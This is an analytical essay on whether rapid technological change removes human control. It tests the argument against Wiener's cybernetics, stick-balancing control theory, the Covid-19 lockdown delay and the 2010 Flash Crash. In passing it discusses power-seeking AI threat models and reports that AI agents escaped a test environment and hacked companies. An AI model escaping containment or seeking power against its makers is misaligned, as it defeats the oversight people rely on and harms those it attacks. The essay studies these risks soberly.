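# Whether rapid technological change threatens human control beyond AI

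## The argument that speed removes human control

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently take away most of its influence over its own future. Most of the reasons people give for counting artificial intelligence among these risks concern the goals AI systems might pursue or the weapons they might help someone build. Another reason, the speed argument, is that events could come to move so fast that people no longer have any real say in how they turn out, even if every machine works as its makers intended and nobody means any harm.

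*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) is the fullest statement of this argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Katja Grace wrote it with Nathan Young and Josh Hart for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They included it in a list of ten arguments, with objections to each, and did not endorse it. One objection they recorded is that the same reasoning supports worry about a wide range of technologies, and people have lived with many fast technologies. The argument can therefore be checked against cases unrelated to AI.

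### The four steps

Slightly reworded, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. The faster things change, the less people can control what happens, because any choice better than a random one takes time.
3. Events could come to move so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

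AI appears only in the first step of the argument. The rest is about people and time, and would not change if the first step named railways or nuclear physics instead.

Grace, Young and Hart define control broadly, to include noticing problems, responding while they are still small, changing course, preparing in advance, and understanding a situation before choosing how to act. Control is thus people's ability to notice what is happening, choose between outcomes and bring about the one they chose. Villagers control a flood, for example, if they see the river rising, decide to save the houses rather than the fields, and open the sluice in time. Speed can prevent any of these steps. Someone who has to press a button before reading the labels still acts, but the result doesn't depend on what they wanted.

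The third step does not fully follow from the second. Even if faster change means less control, control will fall to almost nothing only if the acceleration lasts long enough. Grace and Young use two analogies, which differ on how control runs out. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) compares humanity to someone playing Tetris, the video game in which blocks fall faster as play goes on. With less time for each block, the player makes worse moves and eventually loses. The longer version of the argument uses a car instead. A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking, and even perfect brakes don't shorten the first.

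Real figures make the car picture sharper. According to the AA's *Stopping Distances*, a guide from a British motoring organisation, a car at 20 mph typically travels 6 metres before the driver brakes and another 6 before it stops. At 70 mph the distances are 21 and 75 metres. Suppose a tree falls across the road 15 metres ahead. At 20 mph the driver stops with 3 metres to spare. At 70 mph the car hits the tree at full speed, and better brakes would have made no difference. Even these figures flatter the driver, since they assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds; the road-safety charity Brake cites research that puts the average at 1.5 seconds, which adds 25 metres at 70 mph. (A car that hits a wall before its driver can react had already served the same purpose for the mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).)

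The Tetris player loses control gradually and can see what is coming, while the driver has full control at one distance and none at a slightly shorter one. People will get some warning if they lose control over technology the way the Tetris player does, but they may get none if they lose it the way the driver does.

The fourth step, a judgement about value, was a late addition. A June 2024 draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* argued instead that fast change leaves no time for safety work such as reviewing, preparing and negotiating, and that this work may be important for avoiding arbitrarily bad situations. By August the argument had become one about choosing the future. The draft is easier to defend, since few people doubt that safety work matters. The later version draws a larger conclusion from a much more contestable premise, that futures people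 do not choose tend to be bad.

### Four kinds of speed

"Fast" can mean four different things in the argument, and Grace, Young and Hart list them separately.

AI systems may act faster than the people whose work they take over. Operating speed is how fast a machine or automated system acts once it is running. Non-AI automation, meaning machines and software that act without a person at each step but follow fixed rules instead of learned behaviour, can also act faster than people. The governor that regulated the speed of James Watt's steam engine is an early example of such automation. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), John von Neumann described computers that were already carrying out many millions of preplanned actions per second.

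The remaining versions concern the pace of change, or how fast new technologies appear, spread and alter society. Von Neumann, one of the mathematicians behind the modern computer, also gave an example of this kind of speed. He estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in a decade. A technology can operate quickly but change slowly. A mousetrap, for example, snaps shut faster than anyone can react, but its design has hardly changed in a century.

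New AI systems may arrive faster than comparably important technologies did in the past. The same concern applies to any technology that develops much faster than its predecessors, as computers did in von Neumann's day. AI may also speed up the development of other technologies, including weapons. The danger there is that new weapons arrive quickly, which can happen without AI. Von Neumann feared that even minor nuclear inventions could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

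Finally, society itself may change faster. On this point, Grace, Young and Hart mention only "technological changes", not AI. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that the fear of AI is mostly a fear of change, and he expects very fast cultural change even without AI. So if another technology moved fast enough, something close to the argument's first step could hold in any of these ways in a world without AI.

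### A crash and a future nobody chose

If trading programs set off a stock-market crash and prices recover within the hour, the traders lose control of their machines for that hour. Afterwards they can still find out what happened, argue about it, compensate those who lost money and change the rules.

People could also lose control without any accident. Every machine might do what its owner wanted, and every firm and ministry might carry out its plans, yet their combined effect could be a future that no one would have chosen. People would then have lost steering, meaning control over the long-run direction of a society or of humanity, as distinct from control of one machine or crisis. A country has steered if it decides to give up coal and, forty years later, has done so because of that decision.

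Other losses lie between the two. A government can lose control of a crisis, as when a war scare escalates faster than its diplomats can respond. A society can lose control of a technology's effects, as when a drug reaches millions of people before anyone knows what it does to them. People can lose any one of these kinds of control and keep the others. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

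Losses of control also differ in duration. A loss is permanent if people cannot recover from it, unlike an accident or crisis that ends. The central danger in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that nearly all humans permanently lose power together. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have little power relative to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. By contrast, people might lose the ability to steer technological change for a generation and then regain it.

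An hour-long crash thus differs in kind from an existential catastrophe. A thousand such crashes would show that people often lose control of machines and generally regain it. A failure would be evidence for the larger claim only if its damage spread by itself or destroyed people's means of repairing it. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes bridge failures and plane crashes, whose harm stays where it is, from the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes would resemble the virus.

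### Who holds the argument

Nathan Young wrote in *Request for AI risk quotes*, a public appeal for help with the list, that the compilers were "struggling to find proponents" of the speed argument. He described the argument as the idea that things which might otherwise go well will go badly because they are happening so fast.

Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for early cases in which fairly weak AI systems seek power in unintended ways and people catch and correct them. If "very little calendar time" separates the first significant warning shots from highly capable systems, he writes, that evidence will have less time to influence research and decisions about AI. He calls this "one of the worrying features" of scenarios in which the abilities of the best systems rise very rapidly.

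Carlsmith is concerned about AI that seeks power, a danger that speed makes worse by leaving less time to learn. This falls well short of arguing that speed itself removes human control, and he says outright that serious risks can arise without rapid progress. He also doubts that slow progress would prevent them, since people may recognise a problem without solving it, or press ahead regardless. The compilers were unsure that the quotations fit the arguments. In the *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* as it stood in August 2024, Young gave an 80% chance that any given person quoted would agree that their quotation applied to the argument beside it.

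A much purer version of the argument, which did not involve AI, was published in 1955. Von Neumann blamed the crisis of his time on "the rapidity of progress". He reasoned that human reaction times and habits determine how long most activities take, so faster technology had mostly extended their geographic reach rather than shortened them. Political and economic units had grown larger, and this expansion had absorbed the strain. But technology now had effects on the scale of the whole globe, so further expansion could not absorb further acceleration. He thought banning dangerous technologies would not work because they were too closely related to useful ones. Instead, he called for "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which is an awkward remedy because rapid change leaves less time to make them. Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, but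 he also thought humanity had a talent for coming through such tests, as it did in this case.

The argument has gained proponents. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), warning of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". That month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden". *Sounding an AI Alarm* (Choe, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes even an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety research,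 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By 30 November Amodei was calling for a "speed limit", and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Most of these people fear something about the AI systems themselves and want time to fix it, so they are closer to Carlsmith than to the pure argument about speed. Altman's remark about society comes closest to that argument. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. That addresses a related worry on the AI Impacts list, that people could lose control at any speed of change because machines make better decisions than they do, much as a child king loses control to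 his advisers.

### Five objections

Grace, Young and Hart doubt that AI will generally speed up progress much more than other classes of technology. This is hard to assess without specifying how much faster progress would have to be, and compared with what. Their doubt is less persuasive than it was in 2024, because AI has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a major mathematical problem that had been open for about 150 years. However, rapid progress in mathematics does not establish how fast a whole society will change.

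They also find it unclear that deliberate steering has had much to do with civilisation's survival so far. If it has not, people would lose little by losing it. AI may also speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them. Grace and Young make the more general point that the pace at which humans can take part in events is not fixed. The Tetris player may get quicker along with the blocks, in which case the question is which of them speeds up faster.

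Another objection is that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so anyone who predicts it needs more evidence than someone who predicts a smaller catastrophe. The argument has four steps, each of them hedged. A reader who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument a 24% chance. At 30% a step, the result is below 1%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the argument alone gives little reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

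The remaining objection is that the speed argument overgeneralises. It supports concern about a wide range of technologies, and it may not pick out the ones that deserve it. The second problem is more serious. In a hypothetical case, twenty technologies changed the world quickly and only one of them threatened humanity's future. If the argument fits all twenty, learning that it fits a particular one leaves the chance that this is the dangerous one at 1 in 20, so the argument doesn't help identify it. If the argument fitted the dangerous technology and only four of the harmless ones, the chance would rise to 1 in 5, and the argument would be useful evidence.

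One answer a defender could give is that earlier technologies were fast, but not fast enough to take control away from people. The defender would then have to say how fast is too fast, without first checking which technologies turned out well. Another answer is to accept the implication and say that those technologies really were dangerous. A reader in the online discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* responded this way to a similar objection, that the argument about competent AI systems with bad goals applies equally to corporations. The reader thought it obvious that some corporations could threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check.

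The defender can also add a condition, such as that the harm must spread by itself, as Carlsmith's virus does. Far fewer technologies would then qualify. But the added condition may be what makes them dangerous, with speed only increasing the danger, so the argument would no longer rest on speed alone. Which of these answers holds up depends on what happened when earlier technologies advanced quickly.

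## Why late reaction limits control

The second step of the speed argument, that faster change leaves people with less control, should hold for factories and epidemics as much as for AI. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave the classic defence of this step in a 1960 article for *Science*. He granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished its work, when their criticism would be correct but useless. He argued that to prevent disasters, people's understanding must develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

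His reason was that human action depends on feedback. People use the result of one action to decide on the next, as when a driver sees the car drifting towards the kerb and turns the wheel. They need information as well as strength. Wiener compared the person in charge of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they cannot feel where their legs are. Similarly, the driver who hits the wall in Wiener's example has working brakes but learns too late that they are needed.

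Another of his examples unfolds over months rather than seconds. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and accumulates so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months, but he did not know that he had a reason to. In a chapter added to *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961, Wiener answered people who kept telling him that they could always turn a dangerous machine off. He replied that to do that effectively, they would have to know "whether the danger point has come", and that the speed of digital machines makes the signs of danger harder to notice and think through.

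### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal in September 1960. He had written the program that was Wiener's chief example of a machine escaping its maker's control. The program learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat Samuel.

Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or are derived from those by rules the programmer set, according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him as saying that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

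Samuel's argument does not help the owner of the bottle factory, which also has no will and bankrupts him by doing exactly what he put in. The argument answers the fear that machines will come to dominate people, which Wiener had certainly encouraged by comparing them to clever slaves, but it does not answer the point about speed. Samuel even supplied some evidence for that point. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his explanation that the checkers program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Commenting on Wiener's work two decades later, Samuel (1981) put the computer's speed advantage over the brain at a million-fold, yet still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. He may be right about the blame,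 but slow reaction, the problem at issue here, is also a human failing.

The phrase "as specified in advance" suggests a better reply, which is that people can take as long as they like to choose a machine's rules before they start it, so its speed matters less. The owner of the bottle factory could have included a rule that stopped the line when the warehouse was full. Wiener considered this kind of defence in his later book *God and Golem, Inc.* and accepted that fail-safe devices work against a danger people already understand. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can arrange for it to empty itself rather than explode. But such devices do little against a danger nobody has recognised. People normally plan part of the way, see how things are going and then plan further. If they can't inspect a machine until it has finished, they have to foresee everything at the start.

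The disagreement then depends on how much people can foresee. Speed reduces their control over a machine only a little if they know how it could fail, but a great deal if it could fail in ways they have not imagined. In 1964 nobody had much experience from which to judge this. Burck dismissed similar warnings from two other researchers as one-sided because they rested on "supposition and extrapolation".

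### Balancing a stick

Engineers can calculate how much a delay reduces control in some simple cases, the best known of which is a stick balanced upright on someone's palm. The stick is unstable, meaning that a small deviation grows by itself unless something corrects it. If the stick leans slightly, gravity makes it lean more. A stick hanging from the fingers is stable because gravity pulls it back towards the vertical. The person balancing the upright stick must keep moving the hand to stay underneath it, but takes about 0.3 seconds to turn what the eyes see into a movement, so the hand is always responding to where the stick was a moment earlier.

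Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculated the best that anyone could do under these conditions. The eye always misjudges the stick's position slightly, and the hand then acts on the mistake and makes the stick sway. Let A stand for the worst-case amplification, which is the size of the sway divided by the size of the error that caused it, when the error varies at whatever rhythm does most harm. Then

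ln A ≥ τp

where ln is the natural logarithm, τ is the delay in seconds and p is the rate at which the stick falls away from the vertical. For a light stick p is about √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l is the stick's effective length, two-thirds of its real length. Equivalently, A is at least e^(τp), which is the factor by which the lean of a falling stick grows during the delay.

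With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the formula gives these figures:

| Effective length | Real length | Time for a lean to double | Minimum amplification with a 0.3 s delay | Minimum amplification with a 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 m | 0.22 s | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 25 cm | 37.5 cm | 0.11 s | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 cm | 15 cm | 0.07 s | 19.5 | 7.2 |

With the longer delay, an error of 2 millimetres can make the longest stick sway by 5 millimetres and the shortest by nearly 4 centimetres, however good the balancer is. This is why a pencil is much harder to balance than a broom handle. A stick's weight hardly affects how hard it is to balance. Leong and Doyle point out that a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, though it is more tiring to hold up.

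Better calculation cannot overcome the limit, because the brain has only old information to work with. Even a person who knows the physics perfectly cannot correct an error in what they saw, and that error grows during the delay. If they misjudge the lean of the longest stick by one degree and calculate where it must be 0.3 seconds later, when their hand moves, their estimate is off by about 2.6 degrees.

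The proof makes the same point in algebra. Engineers describe the stick and its controller by two functions, P and C, of a variable s that represents how quickly a signal oscillates, grows or fades. The delay contributes a factor e^(−τs), and the amplification of measurement error is

T = PCe^(−τs) / (1 + PCe^(−τs))

At s = p, the stick's own rate of falling, P is infinite, so C drops out and T equals 1, whoever is balancing the stick. The delay factor there is e^(−τp), so the rest of T must equal e^(τp) for the product to be 1. A standard theorem about such functions guarantees that the rest of T is at least that large for some steady oscillation. The delay shifts a steady oscillation in time without shrinking it, so T is at least that large there too.

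Practice helps because trained people generally have shorter delays, but looking in the right place helps more. The figures in the table assume that the balancer watches a point at least as high as the effective length. Someone who can see only a point half a metre up the longest stick faces a minimum amplification of about 15 instead of 2.6, which is worse than the minimum for the 25-centimetre stick. Poor information can thus reduce a person's control more than a large increase in speed can. Wiener's patient with ataxia is an extreme case.

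Eyesight also shows the effect of delay. A hand shaken in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks much sharper when the head shakes at the same rate. The same eye muscles are used both times, but Leong and Doyle explain that slow visual processing guides them in the first case and a very fast reflex guides them in the second.

The theory also fits how people perform. They balance sticks partly by predicting what the stick will do, yet according to *Balancing with Noise and Delay*, their balancing times match the statistics of an unstable system with noise and delay. The faster the stick falls, the more harm a delay does. In the model in *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of virtual stick balancing, a delay that is short compared with the time scale on which the uncontrolled stick moves has little effect beyond making the stick sway more widely.

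People can keep control of an unstable machine if they can correct a lean before it grows too large. Pilots did this with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was unstable according to a University of Houston history of early flight. Riders do the same with a moving bicycle, which falls over when they stop steering. Instability even made the biplanes of the First World War more manoeuvrable.

### Harms that double

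A similar calculation applies to a harm that grows by feeding on itself. The response lag is the time between the start of a problem and the moment a human correction takes effect. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a harm doubles at regular intervals until people respond. By then it will have multiplied by

2^(response lag / doubling time)

If people take ten years to respond, a harm that doubles every twenty years grows to 1.4 times its original size before they act, while one that doubles every two years grows to 32 times. The growth factor is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. The same formula applies to the stick, where a delay of 0.3 seconds and a doubling time of 0.22 seconds give a factor of 2.6.

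Reacting late matters much less when a harm grows by the same amount each day. If the bottle factory makes 10,000 unsold bottles a day, its owner has about 1.8 million after six months and 3.6 million after a year, so reacting twice as late leaves him with twice as many. If a harm doubles every month, waiting a year instead of six months multiplies it by 64.

Epidemics are the most familiar real case. The British government imposed its first mandatory Covid-19 lockdown on 23 March 2020, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that it should have done so a week earlier. The inquiry's modelling indicates that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England in the first wave. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) gives the reduction as 48%, which means that the week's delay multiplied deaths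 by about 1.9, as it would for any harm that doubled roughly once a week.

The delay also left the government with fewer choices. The inquiry found that if the government had introduced milder restrictions sooner, while there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. There was time to act sooner. By 13 March, ten days before the lockdown began, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The inquiry blamed a "lack of urgency". Part of the delay was therefore a matter of choice, and a government that acted faster against the same virus would have kept more control.

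### Keeping control of a fast process

The speed of a harm matters only relative to how long people take to respond. If everything in the earlier illustration happened ten times faster, people would respond after one year to a harm that doubled about every ten weeks, and it would still grow to 32 times its original size. As with the Tetris player and the falling blocks, the outcome depends on whether the harm or the response speeds up more. Evidence, rather than mathematics, is needed to determine whether institutions have in fact become faster.

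Carrying out decisions faster has limited benefit when most of the lag passes before anyone notices the harm. Suppose it takes six years to notice the harm, three to agree on what to do and one to do it. If the harm doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold over those ten years. Acting immediately after the decision would reduce that to about 23-fold, while noticing the harm after one year instead of six would reduce it to about 6-fold.

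People can shorten the lag by automating the correction, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts and electricity companies do with devices that disconnect a faulty line. But automatic systems also have limits. Engineers use moving surfaces on the wings to suppress flutter, a vibration of the aircraft that can grow by itself. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2024) compares this to balancing a stick and notes that these surfaces can move only so far and so fast. If the aircraft is unstable enough, they cannot stop the vibration.

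Another method is to slow the growth of deviations, or to design the system so that they shrink by themselves. The equations for the behaviour of neutrons in a nuclear reactor are inherently unstable, but the European Nuclear Society's *A Nuclear Reactor* points out that in common designs the fuel and the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons down, have stabilising effects. When the fuel heats up, for example, the chain reaction weakens. Operators of such a reactor therefore do not need to be as fast as the neutrons.

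Prediction works better for societies than for people balancing sticks. The balancer's forecast rests on a slightly mistaken observation, and the error grows as the stick leans further. A government can sometimes act before any deviation occurs, for instance by requiring tests of a drug before anyone sells it, which makes the response lag zero or less. This again relies on specifying things in advance, so it has the weakness Wiener identified, since tests cover only harms that somebody thought of.

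Spare margin also gives people more time to react, as when a driver leaves a longer gap to the car in front or a balanced stick can lean further before it is too far gone to recover. Margin helps little, however, when the harm keeps doubling. If infections double every week, a country that doubles its hospital beds gains one week, whereas doubling the bottle factory's warehouse space would double the time before it filled up.

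These methods reveal a gap in the speed argument's second step. In the stick formula, p measures how fast an error grows, not how fast anything moves or changes. An express train moves quickly, but its rails keep it on course. A new kind of telephone may reach most households within a decade without making any particular mistake grow. Fast change reduces control if it makes errors grow faster than people can correct them, or if, like Wiener's car, it carries people into an obstacle before they can react. Someone who applies the argument to a technology needs to say which of these is likely and why, because the pace of change alone does not establish either.

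### Where societies differ from sticks

Wiener doubted that control theory would work for whole societies. He thought some of his friends were too optimistic in hoping that the ideas in *Cybernetics* would let social scientists match the success of the natural sciences. A study of the stock market may well upset the market, a problem astronomers do not have with the stars. Social scientists also have only short runs of data, since conditions change before they can observe the same thing many times. They can therefore seldom measure anything as definite as p.

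Wiener thought that small, close-knit communities correct themselves quite well, because neighbours have to go on living with one another, while large societies do so very badly. He denied that free markets settle down by themselves, and pointed to booms, slumps, revolutions and wars. If he was right, a modern state is more like the upright stick than the hanging one. But he based this view on his reading of history and game theory, and did not measure it. Booms and slumps also end, which is some evidence that large societies have corrective forces he underrated.

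Everyone can see that a stick being balanced should stay upright, but people in a society disagree about what counts as a deviation. When cars spread, some people saw a danger to pedestrians and others saw freedom to travel, so regulation was delayed partly because people were arguing about what to aim for. A faster response would have cut that argument short, which would not obviously have given people more control over the outcome.

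A society has many controllers, with different delays. Leong and Doyle treat the balancer's delay as one number for simplicity, although they note that large systems have many delays in different places. Some people stay at home in an epidemic before the government tells them to, and a company may withdraw a dangerous product before a court orders it to. The slowest institution may matter little if a quicker one can do the job. But a group that responds quickly can also get in the way of another. For example, one country may restrict a technology and its neighbour may then subsidise it.

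Harms also stop doubling eventually. An epidemic runs short of people to infect, and a product runs short of customers. If the harm in the illustration above could never exceed 8 times its original size, it would not reach 32 times, however late the response came. Long lags therefore do less damage than the formula suggests when a harm has a low limit. A harm would be an existential risk only if it could grow large enough to end people's ability to respond at all. The mathematics of the stick does not show that any harm can grow that large, and a person who drops a stick can try again.

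Slowness can also defeat control. Wiener thought that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of a process slower than a person was science itself, in which fifty years are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist sees only a small part of it and can barely judge whether it still serves the ends he or she cares about. The bottle factory's owner lived to find out about the bottles, but someone who sets off a change that takes a century will never see the result and has to rely on later generations to notice if it goes wrong.

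## Automation that acts faster than its operators

Share trading and electricity supply both depend on non-AI automation that acts before its operators can. If speed takes control away from people, it should already have done so in these two industries. Both also keep records detailed enough to trace failures second by second.

### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' share prices, suddenly dropped by nearly 1,000 points. It then recovered almost as quickly and closed 348 points down. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, needed almost five months to explain the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their final findings to 30 September, and MarketWatch's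 *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Their explanation was incomplete. In 2015 the US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of helping to cause the crash with large orders he never meant to carry out, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud of that kind.

The trouble began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that lets people bet on the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of orders to buy E-minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion that morning. At 2:32 a mutual-fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Within the previous year the company had made a sale at least as large, partly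 by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, whereas these took 20 minutes.

The program's rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and never hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them, increasingly to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the total volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes and by another 1.7% in those last 15 seconds, when orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

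At 2:45:28 a safeguard in the exchange's computers stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the safeguard starts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no order is carried out. Trading then restarts with the same kind of auction that opens the market each day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

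The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Heavy selling alone therefore did not have to bring the price down. It did so when hardly anyone was left to buy, and the pause gave buyers a chance to return.

A five-second trading pause barely gives a person time to read a screen, let alone work out why a market is collapsing. The people who had earlier set the pause's length and its six-point trigger controlled the market during those seconds.

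The crash also did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. Over the four days, these 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower middlemen never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The researchers compared second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price. The slower middlemen's trading pattern changed during the fall, but the high-frequency traders' pattern did not measurably change.

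This closely fits the speed argument, since most of the machines were doing what their owners had built them to do. But the size of the imbalance also mattered. It was several times larger than the middlemen were ever willing to hold, so only other buyers could absorb it. The speed was harmful because it left those buyers too little time. The regulators suggested that prices were moving so fast that long-term investors were either unable or unwilling to step in.

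Automatic pauses did harm in the second half of the crash, which took place in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation, and at about 2:45 many of them stopped at almost the same time. The staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and whether their computers could cope. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms left the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because trading volume had risen nearly tenfold.

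With so few real buyers left, some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post because they must always quote a price. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Within 20 minutes, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' starting prices.

Each firm's pause made sense for that firm and gave people time to think, which they lack according to the speed argument. But the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while leaving sellers' orders in place, whereas the exchange's pause had stopped both sides together. The regulators warned that a crisis can develop when many participants withdraw at once.

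People regained control of the market within half an hour. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, because people had checked their data and resumed trading. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices 60% or more away from normal. This did not undo all of the damage, since someone who had sold at half price got nothing back. Many firms also complained that the process was not transparent.

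### Crashes shorter than a second

The Flash Crash was slow compared with events that had been happening in American shares for years. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched price records from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They defined a crash as a share's price ticking down at least ten times in a row and falling more than 0.8%, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 of them, or about a dozen per trading day across the market. One crash they illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds.

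No person can intervene in an event that short. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that their king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion, and which also fits price changes over longer periods. The power law no longer fit when they included shorter events. They interpret this as an abrupt change, at timescales of about a second, from a market of people and machines to one in which machines alone set prices.

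They explain the change with a model in which N traders each look at the last m price movements, recorded simply as up or down, and choose among strategies for responding to them. The number of distinct strategies is 2^(m+1), so the number of strategies per trader is

η = 2^(m+1) / N

If 1,000 traders look at the last 12 price movements, there are 8,192 strategies, and η, the ratio of strategies to traders, is about 8. Few traders use the same strategy, and their orders largely cancel out. If they look at only the last five movements, there are 64 strategies, η is about 0.06, and an average of nearly 16 traders share each strategy. Those traders buy or sell together without intending to, and the price jumps. Price swings grow in direct proportion to the number of traders when strategies are crowded, rather than roughly with its square root. Johnson and colleagues reason that programs acting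 within a fraction of a second have to be simple, so they look at few past movements and many end up using the same strategies.

In the model, speed itself might cause crashes because it leaves less room for variety. The evidence for this is indirect. Johnson and colleagues had prices but did not know who was trading, and they accept that there may be other explanations. They also suggest a link to the 2008 financial crisis, because the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. That is weak evidence, since bank shares were unusually volatile in those years for reasons unrelated to trading speed.

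*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), by Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, instead blames the market's rules and its division among many competing exchanges. American rules normally prevent an exchange from carrying out a trade if another exchange is displaying a better price. A trader can get round this with an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange carries out immediately, without checking prices elsewhere. A large order of this type can use up an exchange's offers at one price after another and produce a crash in a few milliseconds. If this explanation is right, regulators could prevent many of these crashes by changing a rule, without slowing the machines down.

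More recent evidence also points away from an all-machine phase. Using almost the same definition, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a mostly identical set of 100 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, and nearly all of those were in American Airlines shares, as traders who had bet against various companies rushed to buy back the shares they owed.

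In both years, the gap between the highest price buyers offered and the lowest price sellers asked widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to follow very little trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that most events start when orders briefly run short, often because traders have cancelled theirs, and an ordinary order then moves the price a long way. Both people and machines can cancel orders. An earlier study of 2007 and 2008 found a similar pattern, although by 2019 computers handled 92% of US share trading volume.

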